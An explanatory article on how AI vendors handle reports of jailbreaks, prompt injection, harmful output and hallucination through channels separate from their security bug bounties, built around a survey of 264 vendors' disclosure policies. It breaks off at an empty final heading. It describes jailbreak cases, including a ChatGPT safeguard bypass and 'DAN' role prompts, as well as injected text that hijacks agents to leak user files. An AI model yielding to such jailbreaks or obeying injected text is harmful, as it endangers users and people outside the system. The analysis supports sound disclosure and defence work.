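# Separate reporting channels for AI problems that vendors do not treat as security vulnerabilities

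## How software flaws are reported and where AI models do not fit

Software companies have long invited outsiders to report security bugs, and many pay for the reports. Companies that build or sell AI systems often run the same kind of process but exclude unwanted behaviour by the AI model itself, such as giving dangerous instructions or false answers. They ask people to report those problems through a separate web form, mailbox or feedback button, and usually pay nothing for the reports.

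In late 2024 the researcher Dave Kuszmar found that OpenAI's ChatGPT would give instructions its safeguards should have blocked, such as how to make weapons or drugs. Kuszmar contacted OpenAI soon afterwards. According to heise online's report *ChatGPT*, which relied on the news site BleepingComputer, the company referred him to Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts its bug bounty. But OpenAI excludes such findings on its Bugcrowd page, under the words "STOP. READ THIS. DO NOT SKIM OVER IT.", and asks people to submit them on a different form. The exclusion dates from the programme's launch in April 2023, when TechTarget quoted it.

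Kuszmar's report got through by way of a coordinator, a third party that takes reports and brings the affected vendors together. This one was CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. It notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published a note on Thursday 30 January 2025, CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability* (2025), which records that OpenAI had mitigated the problem. (BleepingComputer found that the method still worked that Thursday morning, as SC Media reported.)

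A company may turn away a report of a working attack on its own chatbot, largely because bug bounties were designed to handle other kinds of flaws.

### The ordinary route for a software bug

Software flaws are usually reported through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first, allows an agreed time for a fix, and then publishes. CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell* divides the process into phases adapted from the international standard ISO/IEC 30111, running from discovery and reporting through validation to remediation. An older edition of the guide adds public awareness and deployment. OpenAI is a convenient example because it has published its terms for nearly every step, on its bounty page and in its CVE assignment policy (2025).

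A researcher who finds a software flaw tells the vendor what it is, where it is and how to trigger it. Vendors want evidence. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, requires a working proof of concept (a demonstration that the attack succeeds) and may close theoretical reports that come from automated scanners or AI tools. Reporting gives the vendor a chance to learn of the flaw before criminals do. In return, the researcher often gets safe harbour, a vendor's promise not to take legal action or close accounts over good-faith research that follows its rules. OpenAI's rules include testing only on one's own accounts and stopping immediately if other people's data turns up.

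The vendor then acknowledges the report, which OpenAI aims to do within three business days. The acknowledgement gives the reporter a dated receipt, which is useful because OpenAI credits only the first person to report a given bug. The vendor gets a contact it can ask for missing details.

Then someone triages the report, deciding whether the bug is real, how severe it is and who should handle it. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) reproduces Google's descriptions of its report statuses. "Accepted" means that a security engineer has decided to file a bug with the product team, although a panel may still rule the report out of scope. If Google closes the report as "won't fix", it explains why, and the researcher can dispute the decision on the same ticket and expect a reply. OpenAI also promises a detailed explanation when it downgrades a finding.

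The vendor is responsible for fixing the flaw, and the researcher keeps it confidential in the meantime so that engineers can work before attackers learn of it. OpenAI also keeps the report confidential, and aims to authorise publication within 90 days of receiving it. Google invites the researcher to check the finished fix, which helps both sides because the person who found the flaw is well placed to notice if it remains.

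Researchers who report vulnerabilities can receive payment and credit. OpenAI's bounty page has listed a usual range of $200 to $6,500 per vulnerability, with nothing for purely informational findings. OpenAI also names the researcher in the published advisory on request. Payment helps the vendor too, by encouraging people to report what they find. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* reminds software maintainers that people who find vulnerabilities have incentives not to report them, sometimes including cash.

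Some bugs also receive a CVE number. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that gives each listed vulnerability its own number so that vendors, customers and researchers know they are discussing the same bug. The number also gives the researcher a permanent record of the find. OpenAI is one of the organisations that may assign these numbers. It often reserves a number and tells the researcher once it has confirmed the bug, but the entry stays private until disclosure. OpenAI generally assigns numbers only for software that it distributes to users, not for problems on its own servers, so even a conventional bug in the servers behind ChatGPT will usually not receive one.

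The last step is publication, on a date the two sides agree on. Users learn whether they need to install an update, and the researcher can talk about the work publicly. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic asks only to coordinate the timing, and researchers remain free to report similar vulnerabilities to other companies. Private programmes can be stricter. To join Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, for example, a researcher has to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids sharing findings without consent.

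Not every vendor offers all of this. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a survey of AI vendors' policies, sort what they found by how much the vendor commits to:

- A bug bounty pays for valid reports.
- A vulnerability disclosure programme sets out what researchers may test and how to report it, but without payment.
- A bare security contact is an email address or other channel with perhaps a few lines of text.

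Vendors often put their contact for security reports in a file called security.txt, which sits at a standard address on their website. OpenAI's file leads to its bounty page and the full text of its disclosure policy. When a vendor gives only a contact, the researcher has no stated rules to follow and cannot know in advance whether the vendor wants the report.

### Confidentiality, integrity, availability

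A bounty or disclosure policy normally has a scope, which states which products and kinds of problem the vendor accepts reports about. Most scopes rest on an old test of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means only the right people can read the data, integrity means only the right people can change the data or the system, and availability means the system works when its users need it. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *CVE Criteria* explains that the CVE Program's official definition of a vulnerability uses the same test. Under that definition, a vulnerability is a weakness in the logic of software or hardware that harms at least one of the three when someone exploits it. OpenAI applies this test to its own systems, the software it distributes, and data.

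In Kuszmar's finding, someone types questions into their own ChatGPT session and gets back instructions for making a weapon. Nobody has read another customer's data or altered a record, and the service is still running for everyone else, so by this test OpenAI has no breach to fix. The danger is to people outside the system, on whom the weapon might be used.

CERT/CC still called the finding a vulnerability and gave it a number in its own series of notes, because an attacker could get past ChatGPT's safety rules and misuse it, perhaps at scale. The three-part test is very common, but an experienced security organisation can reasonably choose not to use it.

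People who find the test for a security vulnerability too narrow for AI tend to talk about flaws instead. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of a written or unwritten policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. Under this definition, security vulnerabilities are flaws, and so is a chatbot's tendency to give bad medical advice if that violates the vendor's policy.

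### Jailbreaks, injections, harmful answers and false ones

Kuszmar found a jailbreak, which is input that makes a model give answers its safeguards are meant to block. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of blocked request, so it is much more serious than one that works for only a single topic.

Prompt injection is text that a model wrongly obeys as an instruction. Unlike jailbreaking, it usually harms someone other than the attacker. The injection is indirect when an attacker plants the text in material that the model reads for another person, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, a second programme opened in March 2026 for some problems outside conventional security, covers these attacks. In OpenAI's description, the attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent (a model that takes actions on a user's behalf) and tricks it into taking a harmful action or leaking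 the user's sensitive information. A leak of private data is a breach of confidentiality whether or not a language model was involved, and Piao and colleagues found that vendors accept prompt injection more often than jailbreaks.

Harmful output is a looser category. The travel company Priceline, one of the surveyed vendors, defines it as "harmful, inappropriate, or misleading responses". Harmful output doesn't require an attacker, since an ordinary user can get a harmful answer to an ordinary question.

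A hallucination is a false answer stated as fact. OpenAI's bounty page uses the word slightly differently, for cases in which the model produces fake secrets or simulates a computer running code. These cases matter to a triage team because a researcher can sincerely report a break-in that exists only in the model's output.

Jailbreaks, harmful output and hallucinations are model problems, meaning unwanted behaviour of the model itself rather than a breach of the systems around it. Prompt injection can be both, because it begins with the model misreading some text and can end with stolen data.

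### Why a model's behaviour is awkward to report as a bug

A vendor that dropped the three-part test and accepted reports of model problems would still have trouble handling them. The usual reporting process is designed for bugs that can each be identified as a single flaw, reproduced by repeating the same steps, and patched by an engineer.

A conventional bug can be traced to particular lines of code, but a model's bad answer generally cannot, because the model works by probabilistic rules learned from vast amounts of data. That makes it hard to tell separate problems apart. If two people get the same forbidden answer with differently worded prompts, they may have found one bug or two. OpenAI credits the first person to report a unique vulnerability that leads to a change in code or configuration. With a jailbreak, it is unclear what "unique" would mean, and the remedy may be a round of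 retraining that draws on hundreds of reports.

Triage normally means that someone at the vendor follows the researcher's steps and sees the same failure, but a model can refuse a request and then comply with an identical one a minute later. Some jailbreaks work more consistently. When CERT/CC tested Kuszmar's jailbreak, ChatGPT removed the prompt with a notice that it violated usage policies and then answered it anyway, several times in a row. But in general, a report on a model's answers has to include a failure rate. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, recommend that researchers state how often the bad output appears for the relevant prompts. OpenAI's safety bounty requires an agent hijack to work at least 50% of the time.

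The result can also depend on the model version, mode, and product the researcher used. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need these details to fix anything, but most of the reporting systems the team surveyed either ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box.

An engineer can patch faulty code, ship the update and confirm that the old attack fails. To change what a model does, the vendor may have to retrain it or put a filter in front of it, and someone may get around either with new wording. OpenAI gives roughly this reason on its bounty page, which says that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

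### The separate channel

Some vendors provide a separate channel, outside their security reporting process, for the AI problems that process excludes. OpenAI's bounty page links to a web form for feedback on model behaviour. Other vendors provide an email address, typically something like safety@ followed by the company's domain, or a reporting function in the app. Piao and colleagues also found vendors that merely tell people to report AI issues to the AI developer team. None of these channels offered a reward.

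A vendor's promises about security reports, such as a prompt reply or credit for the finder, don't automatically apply to reports sent through a separate channel for AI problems, though some may. For example, OpenAI extends its safe harbour to research on model problems if the researcher follows its policy, even though it doesn't accept the resulting reports through Bugcrowd.

In their survey, Piao and colleagues call this arrangement a "back channel". Their own term is a little unfortunate, since a back channel is usually discreet or unofficial, and vendors publish these routes openly, often on the same page where they announce the exclusion. Even so, Longpre and colleagues report that many of the AI flaw researchers they talked to were unaware of existing reporting options, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic. They also report that developers often have two or three email addresses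 for different kinds of report.

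## How many AI vendors use a separate channel

Piao and colleagues examined 264 AI vendors and placed eight (about 3%), including OpenAI, in their "back channel" group. The true number is higher because the group omits Google and Anthropic, which also send jailbreak reports to a separate channel.

The survey is on the programme of the 2026 USENIX Security conference. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) is an earlier version. The researchers knew of no previous systematic study of how disclosure policies treat AI problems.

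### Who has a reporting channel

To choose their sample, the researchers started from product lists that Gartner, a market research firm, publishes for buyers. They did not rely on marketing because companies sometimes market a product as AI when it contains very little. They used nine AI categories, including model providers, coding assistants and data science platforms. They counted a company that appeared on several lists once, under its most significant product, so a developer of foundation models (the large general-purpose models that other products run on) counts as a model provider even if it also sells a coding assistant.

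The team then looked for each of the 264 companies' policies in security.txt files, on three bug bounty platforms and through web searches. Of these companies, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% ran a vulnerability disclosure programme, and another 21 (8%) gave only a security contact. The remaining 96 (36%) had no reporting channel for any kind of vulnerability. The team may have missed a few contacts, but an outsider with a bug to report would probably miss them too.

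That left 168 policy documents to read. Only 48 companies, 18% of the whole sample, mentioned AI problems in theirs. Model providers did so most often, at 48%. Among data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel at all. This may matter less because attackers can't reach those products as easily as a public chatbot.

The researchers divided the AI passages in those 48 policies into 422 short pieces and labelled each by theme, such as an excluded problem or a reason for excluding it. To check that the labels did not depend on who applied them, two researchers separately labelled the same 100 pieces. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One researcher then labelled the rest. The score supports the labels on individual passages, but Piao and colleagues report no such check on how they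 sorted companies into groups, which produced the figure of eight.

### Supporters, integrationists and back channels

The researchers call their three main groups proactive, silent and restrictive, and split the proactive group of 46 vendors into three parts.

| Group | Vendors | How they treat AI problems |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive: active supporters | 9 | Encourage reports and publish detailed rules for them |
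| Proactive: integrationists | 29 | Add AI products or problems to their ordinary policy, with little explanation |
| Proactive: back channel | 8 | Keep AI problems out of the security process but name another place to send them |
| Silent | 115 | Have a policy or contact that does not mention AI |
| Restrictive | 103 | Reject AI reports (7) or have no reporting channel at all (96) |

The active supporters are Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic, Hugging Face, Priceline, Mozilla, Atlassian and Skyscanner. Amazon, Apple and Nvidia are among the integrationists. Piao and colleagues' examples of the back-channel group are OpenAI, the model developer Cohere, the file-storage company Dropbox, the design platform Canva and the code-hosting site GitHub. They also quote the policy of the browser maker Brave.

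A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept an AI report. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has such a policy, yet it has patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent. Another 49 of these vendors host their policies on bounty platforms. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, two of the largest, have added AI categories to their submission forms, so a researcher can file the report but can't know in advance whether the vendor considers it in scope.

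The label "restrictive" is also harsh for most of the companies it covers. The 96 without any reporting channel do not accept reports of ordinary bugs either, and many may be young companies that have not set up a process. Only seven vendors explicitly refuse AI reports. The travel site Tripadvisor says attacks on its AI systems are ineligible, while the bank Nubank describes its exclusion of applications built on language models as temporary.

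The 46 proactive vendors and the seven that reject AI reports add up to 53, but the researchers count only 48 vendors that mention AI. This discrepancy of five hardly affects the broad finding that most vendors have no stated position on AI problems, though it matters more for a group of only eight vendors.

Policies that mention AI tend to be fuller in general. Of these, 67% include a safe harbour and 65% give a timeline for responding, compared with 18% and 31% of policies that don't mention AI. Vendors also tend to pay normal rates for the AI problems they accept, so the main question for someone who has found one is usually whether the vendor will accept it. Of the 33 bounties found with public prices for such problems, twenty used the same prices as for other bugs, nine paid more than for most conventional bugs of similar severity, and four paid less.

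### Which AI problems vendors accept

The answer depends heavily on the type of problem. The team recorded each type of AI problem that a vendor explicitly put in or out of scope, which produced 140 entries, 94 of them acceptances. These are eight of the eighteen types:

| Type of problem | Vendors accepting | Vendors excluding | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
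| Getting around limits on what a user may do | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (stealing a model) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (tampering with training data) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The shares are calculated from the counts. In their text, Piao and colleagues give both 42% and 45% for harmful output, and both 14% and 17% for hallucination.

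Vendors nearly always accept an AI problem when it gives someone unauthorized access to data or functions. They also take model extraction seriously, probably because the model is their valuable property. They are much less likely to accept a problem with the model's answers.

The figure for harmful output probably overstates how many vendors want reports of dangerous or offensive answers, because the category also includes insecure output, some of which is a conventional software security issue. For example, the workplace search company Glean accepts reports of "insecure output handling", which usually means that an application passes a model's output to another system without checking it.

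All these counts are small. Only eleven vendors took a position on jailbreaks, and if one of the eight that exclude them changed its policy, the acceptance rate would rise from 27% to 36%.

The researchers also compared the policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures submitted by journalists, users and researchers. Of its 1,130 incidents up to December 2024, they linked 320 to vendors whose policies mention AI. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of those incidents and misinformation another 15%, which puts content safety at 41%, though the researchers give 47% in another passage. Only 5% of the surveyed vendors accept reports about such content. OpenAI accounted for about a fifth of all company mentions and 26% of those concerning misinformation, and its security bounty excludes false answers.

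Vendors seem to exclude many of the problems that most often cause public trouble, but the incident data can't show how large the mismatch is. The database relies heavily on news coverage, and reporters are more likely to cover a famous chatbot's false answer than a security hole the vendor quietly patched. More than half of the incidents also date from before 2023, so many probably involve older kinds of AI than today's chatbots.

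Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track content problems through dedicated safety reporting and share data so that outside researchers can study the harm. They do not argue that vendors should put these problems in scope. A separate channel could support both tracking and research if the vendor published what it received.

### Why eight is too low

Google is the clearest omission from the back-channel group. Google's (2023) criteria for AI bug reports include a category for misleading, false or prohibited content that people generate in their own sessions, with jailbreaks as an example, and Google sends reports of such content to a dedicated channel. Piao and colleagues quote its statement about this channel but count Google as an active supporter, presumably because it also publishes detailed rules for AI problems and pays for reports of many of them. Each vendor could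 belong to only one group, even if it fitted two.

Anthropic also fits two categories. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes content issues with its models' responses and directs jailbreaks and other safety concerns to a mailbox, usersafety@anthropic.com. Anthropic also runs a bounty for universal jailbreaks, so the researchers had good reason to call it a supporter, but narrower jailbreaks still go to the mailbox. Counting Google and Anthropic, at least ten of the surveyed vendors send some model problems to a separate channel.

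Some vendors send reporters to another company. Dropbox tells researchers to report abuse of third-party AI models to the model's developer, giving OpenAI's feedback form as an example. Dropbox therefore counts as a back-channel vendor, though it may not run a channel of its own. As of May 2026, Microsoft, an active supporter, similarly excluded vulnerabilities in OpenAI's model from its AI bounty and asked researchers to report them directly to OpenAI. One company may therefore receive complaints about several companies' products.

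This is close to what Piao and colleagues recommend. They want vendors that build on someone else's model either to forward relevant reports or to disclose which model they use and point researchers to its developer's policy. The arrangement makes sense if the fault is in the model, but an outsider often can't tell whether a bad answer comes from the model or from the vendor's setup, and may not know whose model it is.

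The survey also misses channels that vendors announce outside their security policies, because the researchers did not examine companies' other AI documents. Cohere's usage policy gives an email address for model safety issues, safety@cohere.com, and invites users of its hosted platform to report bad outputs with a thumbs-down button. A vendor in the silent group could offer the same channels without being counted. The researchers also couldn't see the scope of ten private bounty programmes, which is visible only to invited participants.

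The number of vendors is a poor guide to how many people the practice affects, because it gives Brave the same weight as OpenAI. The ten vendors with a separate channel include the developers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, so anyone who finds a jailbreak in a leading chatbot is quite likely to encounter one, even though most AI vendors have never announced such a channel.

A policy also states only where reports should go. Piao and colleagues had no information on how vendors handled the reports, and they suggest that future research find out which department receives them.

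### AI clauses since 2018

The team compared older copies of vendors' policies from the Internet Archive with bounty platforms' change logs to see how vendors arrived at these rules. It found 205 AI-related changes at 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025.

Tripadvisor wrote the earliest clause in December 2018 to exclude its AI product from its bounty. Asana, which makes project management software, came next with a note that it would consider reports of prompt injection. Piao and colleagues date this note to March 2020 in one passage and June 2020 in another. Both dates are surprisingly early, since people only began using "prompt injection" for attacks on language models in 2022, so the archived copy may be worth rechecking. The search company Coveo followed in 2021, and Dropbox and the messaging company Sendbird in 2022.

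Vendors changed their AI rules more often after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Seven did so in 2023, at least twenty in 2024, and more than fifteen in the first eight months of 2025. Most of these vendors became more open to AI reports. In 2023, five of the seven either began accepting them or expanded their rules for them. But four vendors also added exclusions that year, such as for off-topic chatbot answers. Over the whole period, 38% of the changes concerned what a vendor accepts and 19% what it excludes.

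Vendors were often slow to respond to academic research. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did so in 2023. A vendor might have accepted one earlier under its general terms. More than half of 260 papers sampled from four major security conferences between 2020 and 2024 dealt with attacks on models, such as extraction and poisoning. Academic security research had much the same technical focus as the vendors' policies, although a sample from security conferences would naturally lean that way.

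OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from its bug bounty in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out, and has kept the exclusion for more than three years. Slowness on the vendor's part can't explain that exclusion, though it may explain why 115 vendors don't mention AI.

The named back-channel vendors have mostly kept their arrangements since the survey ended in August 2025. Dropbox still had its clause on third-party models in August 2026. Cohere last updated its usage policy in November 2024, so its safety mailbox predates the survey and remains in place. Its security page offers possible rewards for conventional vulnerabilities. As of September 2025, the general rules on Canva's public bounty page did not mention AI, so a researcher could easily overlook the separate route that the survey recorded.

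OpenAI has changed the most, by adding its safety bounty. Jailbreaks remain outside that programme, as ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports, though OpenAI runs occasional private campaigns. Adobe, which the survey classed as an integrationist, has also announced a wider scope and new incentives for AI security research, which would bring it closer to the active supporters.

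GitHub now rewards fewer kinds of reports about Copilot, its AI coding assistant. In May 2026, GitHub's *Ineligible submissions* listed six kinds that it would not reward, including off-topic conversations and prompt injections without a concrete security impact. By November, GitHub had added several more. For example, it now rejects reports that Copilot's coding agent proposed insecure code, because a human is supposed to review the code before using it. Researchers can still report insecure patterns in Copilot's suggestions to copilot-safety@github.com, outside the bounty program.

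## How vendors separate security bugs from model problems, and whether their reasons hold

OpenAI and Google sort reports mainly by what the attack does to someone's account, private data or systems, and give little weight to how alarming the model's answer is. xAI, which develops the Grok models, sorts them by the type of attack, so a finding that counts as a security bug at Google may count as a safety complaint at xAI.

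### What the exclusion clauses cover

As of November 2025, OpenAI listed four examples of safety issues outside its security bounty. One is jailbreaks, such as the "DAN" prompts that tell ChatGPT to play a character without rules. The others are getting the model to say bad things to you, to explain how to do bad things, and to write malicious code for you. In every example, only the person who typed the request receives the answer.

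OpenAI makes an exception when a problem with a prompt or response also has a directly verifiable effect on the security of an in-scope service. ChatGPT can run Python code inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, and OpenAI treats this as an intended feature. Researchers who think they have escaped the sandbox must therefore include evidence, namely the output of a command that identifies the operating system; a chat response describing an escape is not enough. OpenAI lists the output that means they are still inside.

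In "very limited cases", OpenAI may also reward research papers on model safety or on the disclosure of training data or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model).

Google published its rule in 2023 as a table of attack scenarios. For most of them, scope depends on whether the attack has a victim other than the person using the model. A prompt injection is in scope if the victim can't see it and it changes the victim's account or other assets, or if it reaches a tool whose responses are used to make decisions that directly affect other users. Jailbreaks and false answers in a user's own session are out of scope.

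Google applies this condition strictly. Suppose an attacker tampers with a model's training data so that other people get the answers the attacker wants. Under the 2023 rules, Google accepts a report of this attack only if a product uses the model's output to change a victim's account or data, not if the output merely misleads the victim.

In October 2025 Google moved these reports into a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program and kept the emphasis on victims. The most serious of its eight categories covers attacks that change a victim's account or data with a clear security impact, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The program also accepts reports of sensitive information leaked without the user's approval, theft of a model's parameters, and attacks that persistently disable a service. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, instead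 direct reports of content problems to the feedback function inside each product.

xAI's split is simpler. In a version of its security.txt file that expired in June 2026, xAI gives safety@x.ai as the address for "model safety issues (prompt injection, jailbreaking, etc)". Product security reports go to HackerOne or to another mailbox, and they have to be reproducible and demonstrate a security impact. The company has since become SpaceXAI. Its bounty rules still exclude model issues and name the same safety mailbox, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report. (Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for AI developers, and Rich Barton-Cooper has personally reported jailbreaks, so both know the process well and have a stake in changing it.)

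xAI names a technique, whereas OpenAI and Google mostly name a result. This matters for prompt injection in particular, because the same technique can make a chatbot talk like a pirate or empty someone's mailbox.

### Does Google exclude prompt injection?

Several news reports on Google's 2025 programme got this wrong. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* listed prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as out of scope, while the news digest OODA Loop described the programme as paying for all three.

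Google does accept prompt injections that harm a victim. According to heise online's report *Google*, qualifying bugs include injections that the victim can't see and that change the victim's account. In one example, a manipulated Google Calendar entry lets an attacker open the victim's smart shutters and switch the lights on or off. SecurityWeek lists changes to a victim's account and leaks of sensitive data as in scope, and an attacker would often use prompt injection to cause them.

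The confusion probably comes from the announcement by Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, two security engineering managers at Google. They separated security and abuse bugs from "content-related issues", and asked people to report the latter through in-product feedback. The sentence TechRadar quotes gives jailbreaks and alignment issues as examples. But SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine both include prompt injection too, and list the three items in the same order, so Google may well have mentioned it near that sentence. If so, Google probably meant that an injection is a content issue when it produces only bad text.

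Parsons and Bennett also admitted that the scope of Google's AI rewards "wasn't always clear" under the earlier rules. The new rules could evidently be misunderstood too. A researcher who relied on the press coverage might have reported a serious account takeover through a feedback button.

### Five reports under three policies

The table applies the rules of OpenAI, Google and xAI to five possible findings. Some entries are interpretations, because no policy explicitly covers every case.

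| Finding | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text makes an agent leak a user's files | Accepts | Accepts | Unclear: an injection, but also a data leak |
| A chatbot gives dangerous instructions in the finder's own session | Excludes; feedback form | Excludes; in-product feedback | Safety mailbox |
| A chatbot states a falsehood about a real person | Excludes; feedback form | Excludes; in-product feedback | Probably safety mailbox |
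| A chatbot reveals confidential system information | Accepts if the security impact is verifiable | Accepts if the information is sensitive | Accepts if the report shows a security impact |
| A universal jailbreak works on several vendors' models | Excludes from its security bounty | Excludes; in-product feedback | Safety mailbox |

The leaked files are the easiest case for OpenAI and Google, because the victim is a user who did nothing wrong and private data has left the account. As Piao and colleagues describe the reasoning, a vendor should pay to fix a bug that leaks sensitive user data whether the attacker used a prompt injection or an SQL injection, a much older attack that inserts commands into a database query. At xAI, the finder could plausibly report to either of two places. HackerOne is probably the better choice, with a report that describes the stolen files first and the injection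 second, because xAI ties its payouts to security impact. It also invites people who are unsure of the impact to submit a detailed report and ask.

All three companies would reject a report of the dangerous instructions. Google could reject it on two grounds, since it also excludes harmful answers that are already available online. Neither Google nor OpenAI makes an exception in these rules for unusually dangerous answers. Under them, a recipe for a nerve agent is content in the finder's own session, just as a far less harmful recipe would be.

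The falsehood can harm someone other than the user. A chatbot may wrongly tell an employer that a job applicant has a criminal record, even if the applicant has never used the product. But Google's rules mainly cover victims who have an account or data that an attacker can tamper with, and they class factually incorrect answers as content. If the employer rejects the applicant because of the false record, the applicant loses the job whether the model made the error unprompted or an attacker caused it by hiding text in a web page. Yet Google might accept a report of the attack as an injection into a tool that makes decisions about people, provided that the applicant counts as a "victim user".

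Reports of leaked confidential information need more careful checking because models make up secrets. Google accepts reports of an extracted system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions to the model, only if the prompt contains sensitive information. Extracted training data must be sensitive and non-public, and details of the model itself must include the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model. OpenAI excludes made-up secrets. The best way to prove that a password is real is to use it, but OpenAI forbids researchers to use confidential data and tells them to stop testing as soon as they find any. They may therefore have to report a suspicion and rely on OpenAI to check it.

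Vendors differ most on universal jailbreaks. Anthropic pays for some of them through its bounty, and OpenAI has offered a reward for one that defeats its biology safeguards, though both companies first select who may take part. Google, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Someone whose jailbreak works on all five companies' models could therefore qualify for a five-figure reward at two of them but have only a safety mailbox or a feedback button at others.

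### Why vendors exclude model problems

Piao and colleagues counted the reasons vendors give in their policies for excluding AI problems. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven cited behaviour they regard as normal for a model, five cited poor reproducibility and four cited low risk. Only two argued that they couldn't patch the problem, but one was OpenAI, and Google has made a similar case at greater length.

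### "Not discrete bugs"

OpenAI's main argument is that engineers can't fix a model problem directly. OpenAI also excludes disallowed content from its newer safety bounty for this reason, calling such cases "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". The quotation comes from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

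Google described the difficulty in more practical terms in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, a review from late 2024. Google pays the first person who reports a bug, so its reward panel would have to decide which reworded jailbreaks are duplicates.

However, Google already had a way to deal with this. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which governed AI reports until October 2025, define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. For example, Google accepts a report of a technique for posting enough undetected fake reviews to change a rating on Google Maps, but not a report that a particular business has fake ratings. The panel can also give a single reward for several reports that it considers closely related. A jailbreak bounty could work the same way, by paying for a reusable method and treating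 the individual prompts as examples of it.

In the same rules, Google describes abuse risks as "often inherent to product features". Piao and colleagues took the title of their paper from this sentence and present it as a reason for putting content safety out of scope. In the rules, it explains why Google often wants to protect a feature against exploitation at scale instead of switching it off, and it introduces a programme that pays up to $13,337 for reports of such risks. Google was therefore willing to pay for reports of problems that it did not expect to solve with a single fix. The lack of a single fix makes a bounty harder to run, but it can't by itself explain why jailbreaks are excluded.

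### "The user's own session"

Google also argues that a jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who performs it, which makes the impact on users hard to assess. This follows an old security convention of excluding attacks that harm only the attacker, since the vendor has no one else to protect. xAI, for instance, excludes "self-exploitation".

The convention works well when someone coaxes a chatbot into swearing, but badly when a jailbreak helps someone build a weapon, because the victims are outside the system. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can design explosive devices and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks. In the same 2024 review, Google acknowledges that jailbreaks have real, negative effects.

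Google also doesn't always require the victim to be one of its users. It pays for reports of ways to steal a confidential model's weights, which an attacker could do from an ordinary account without touching anyone else's. That theft puts Google's own intellectual property at risk. Google may have good commercial reasons to treat this as more urgent than a stranger's safety, but the attacker's use of their own session doesn't justify the difference.

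Google's rules already contain a better test, in the clause that excludes harmful answers available online. It compares what the model provides with what a person could have found anyway. Used alone, this test would exclude most jailbreaks that researchers post for fun and keep the few that give real help with a weapon. It would also be expensive, because an expert in chemistry or biology would have to judge whether the answer is correct, whereas almost any triager can see within a minute that a report involves only one session. I suspect this saving explains much of the single-session rule's appeal.

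### "An infinite number of possible jailbreaks"

Google warns that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks and that mitigating them all may be completely infeasible. The first claim is plausible, since people can keep rewording a refused request. If it is true, a vendor that pays for each jailbreak could spend a great deal and still have a model that is about as easy to jailbreak as before.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Infinitely many prompts may fall into a manageable number of classes, and a report would then be valuable for revealing a new class. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give no success rates for these methods, so it is hard to know how many classes there are or how long a block lasts before someone gets around it.

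Their other evidence is research by one of them, which found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, publicly available techniques. This supports Google's worry about the number of jailbreaks, and these were the serious kind. But the wording suggests that the other two models held up better. If they did, the number depends heavily on how well a vendor defends its model, and reports could help vendors improve those defenses.

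Vendors pay for reports of bugs in ordinary software even though they can't eliminate every bug there either, so the impossibility of a perfect fix doesn't by itself rule out a bounty. Piao and colleagues note that foundational research finds both modern computers and neural networks too complex to secure completely. They quote the security researcher Ross Anderson's description of the software industry's habit: "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version three". They think AI companies may be following the same path, using external filters to compensate for underlying models that remain insecure.

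Some vendors pay for universal jailbreaks. They limit the cost by paying only for a single method that defeats the safeguards on all or most of a fixed list of forbidden questions. These programs contradict the claim that a vendor can't run a jailbreak bounty, but they also partly support Google's position, since none of these companies has offered to pay members of the public for every jailbreak they find.

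### "Long-term, model-wide safety training"

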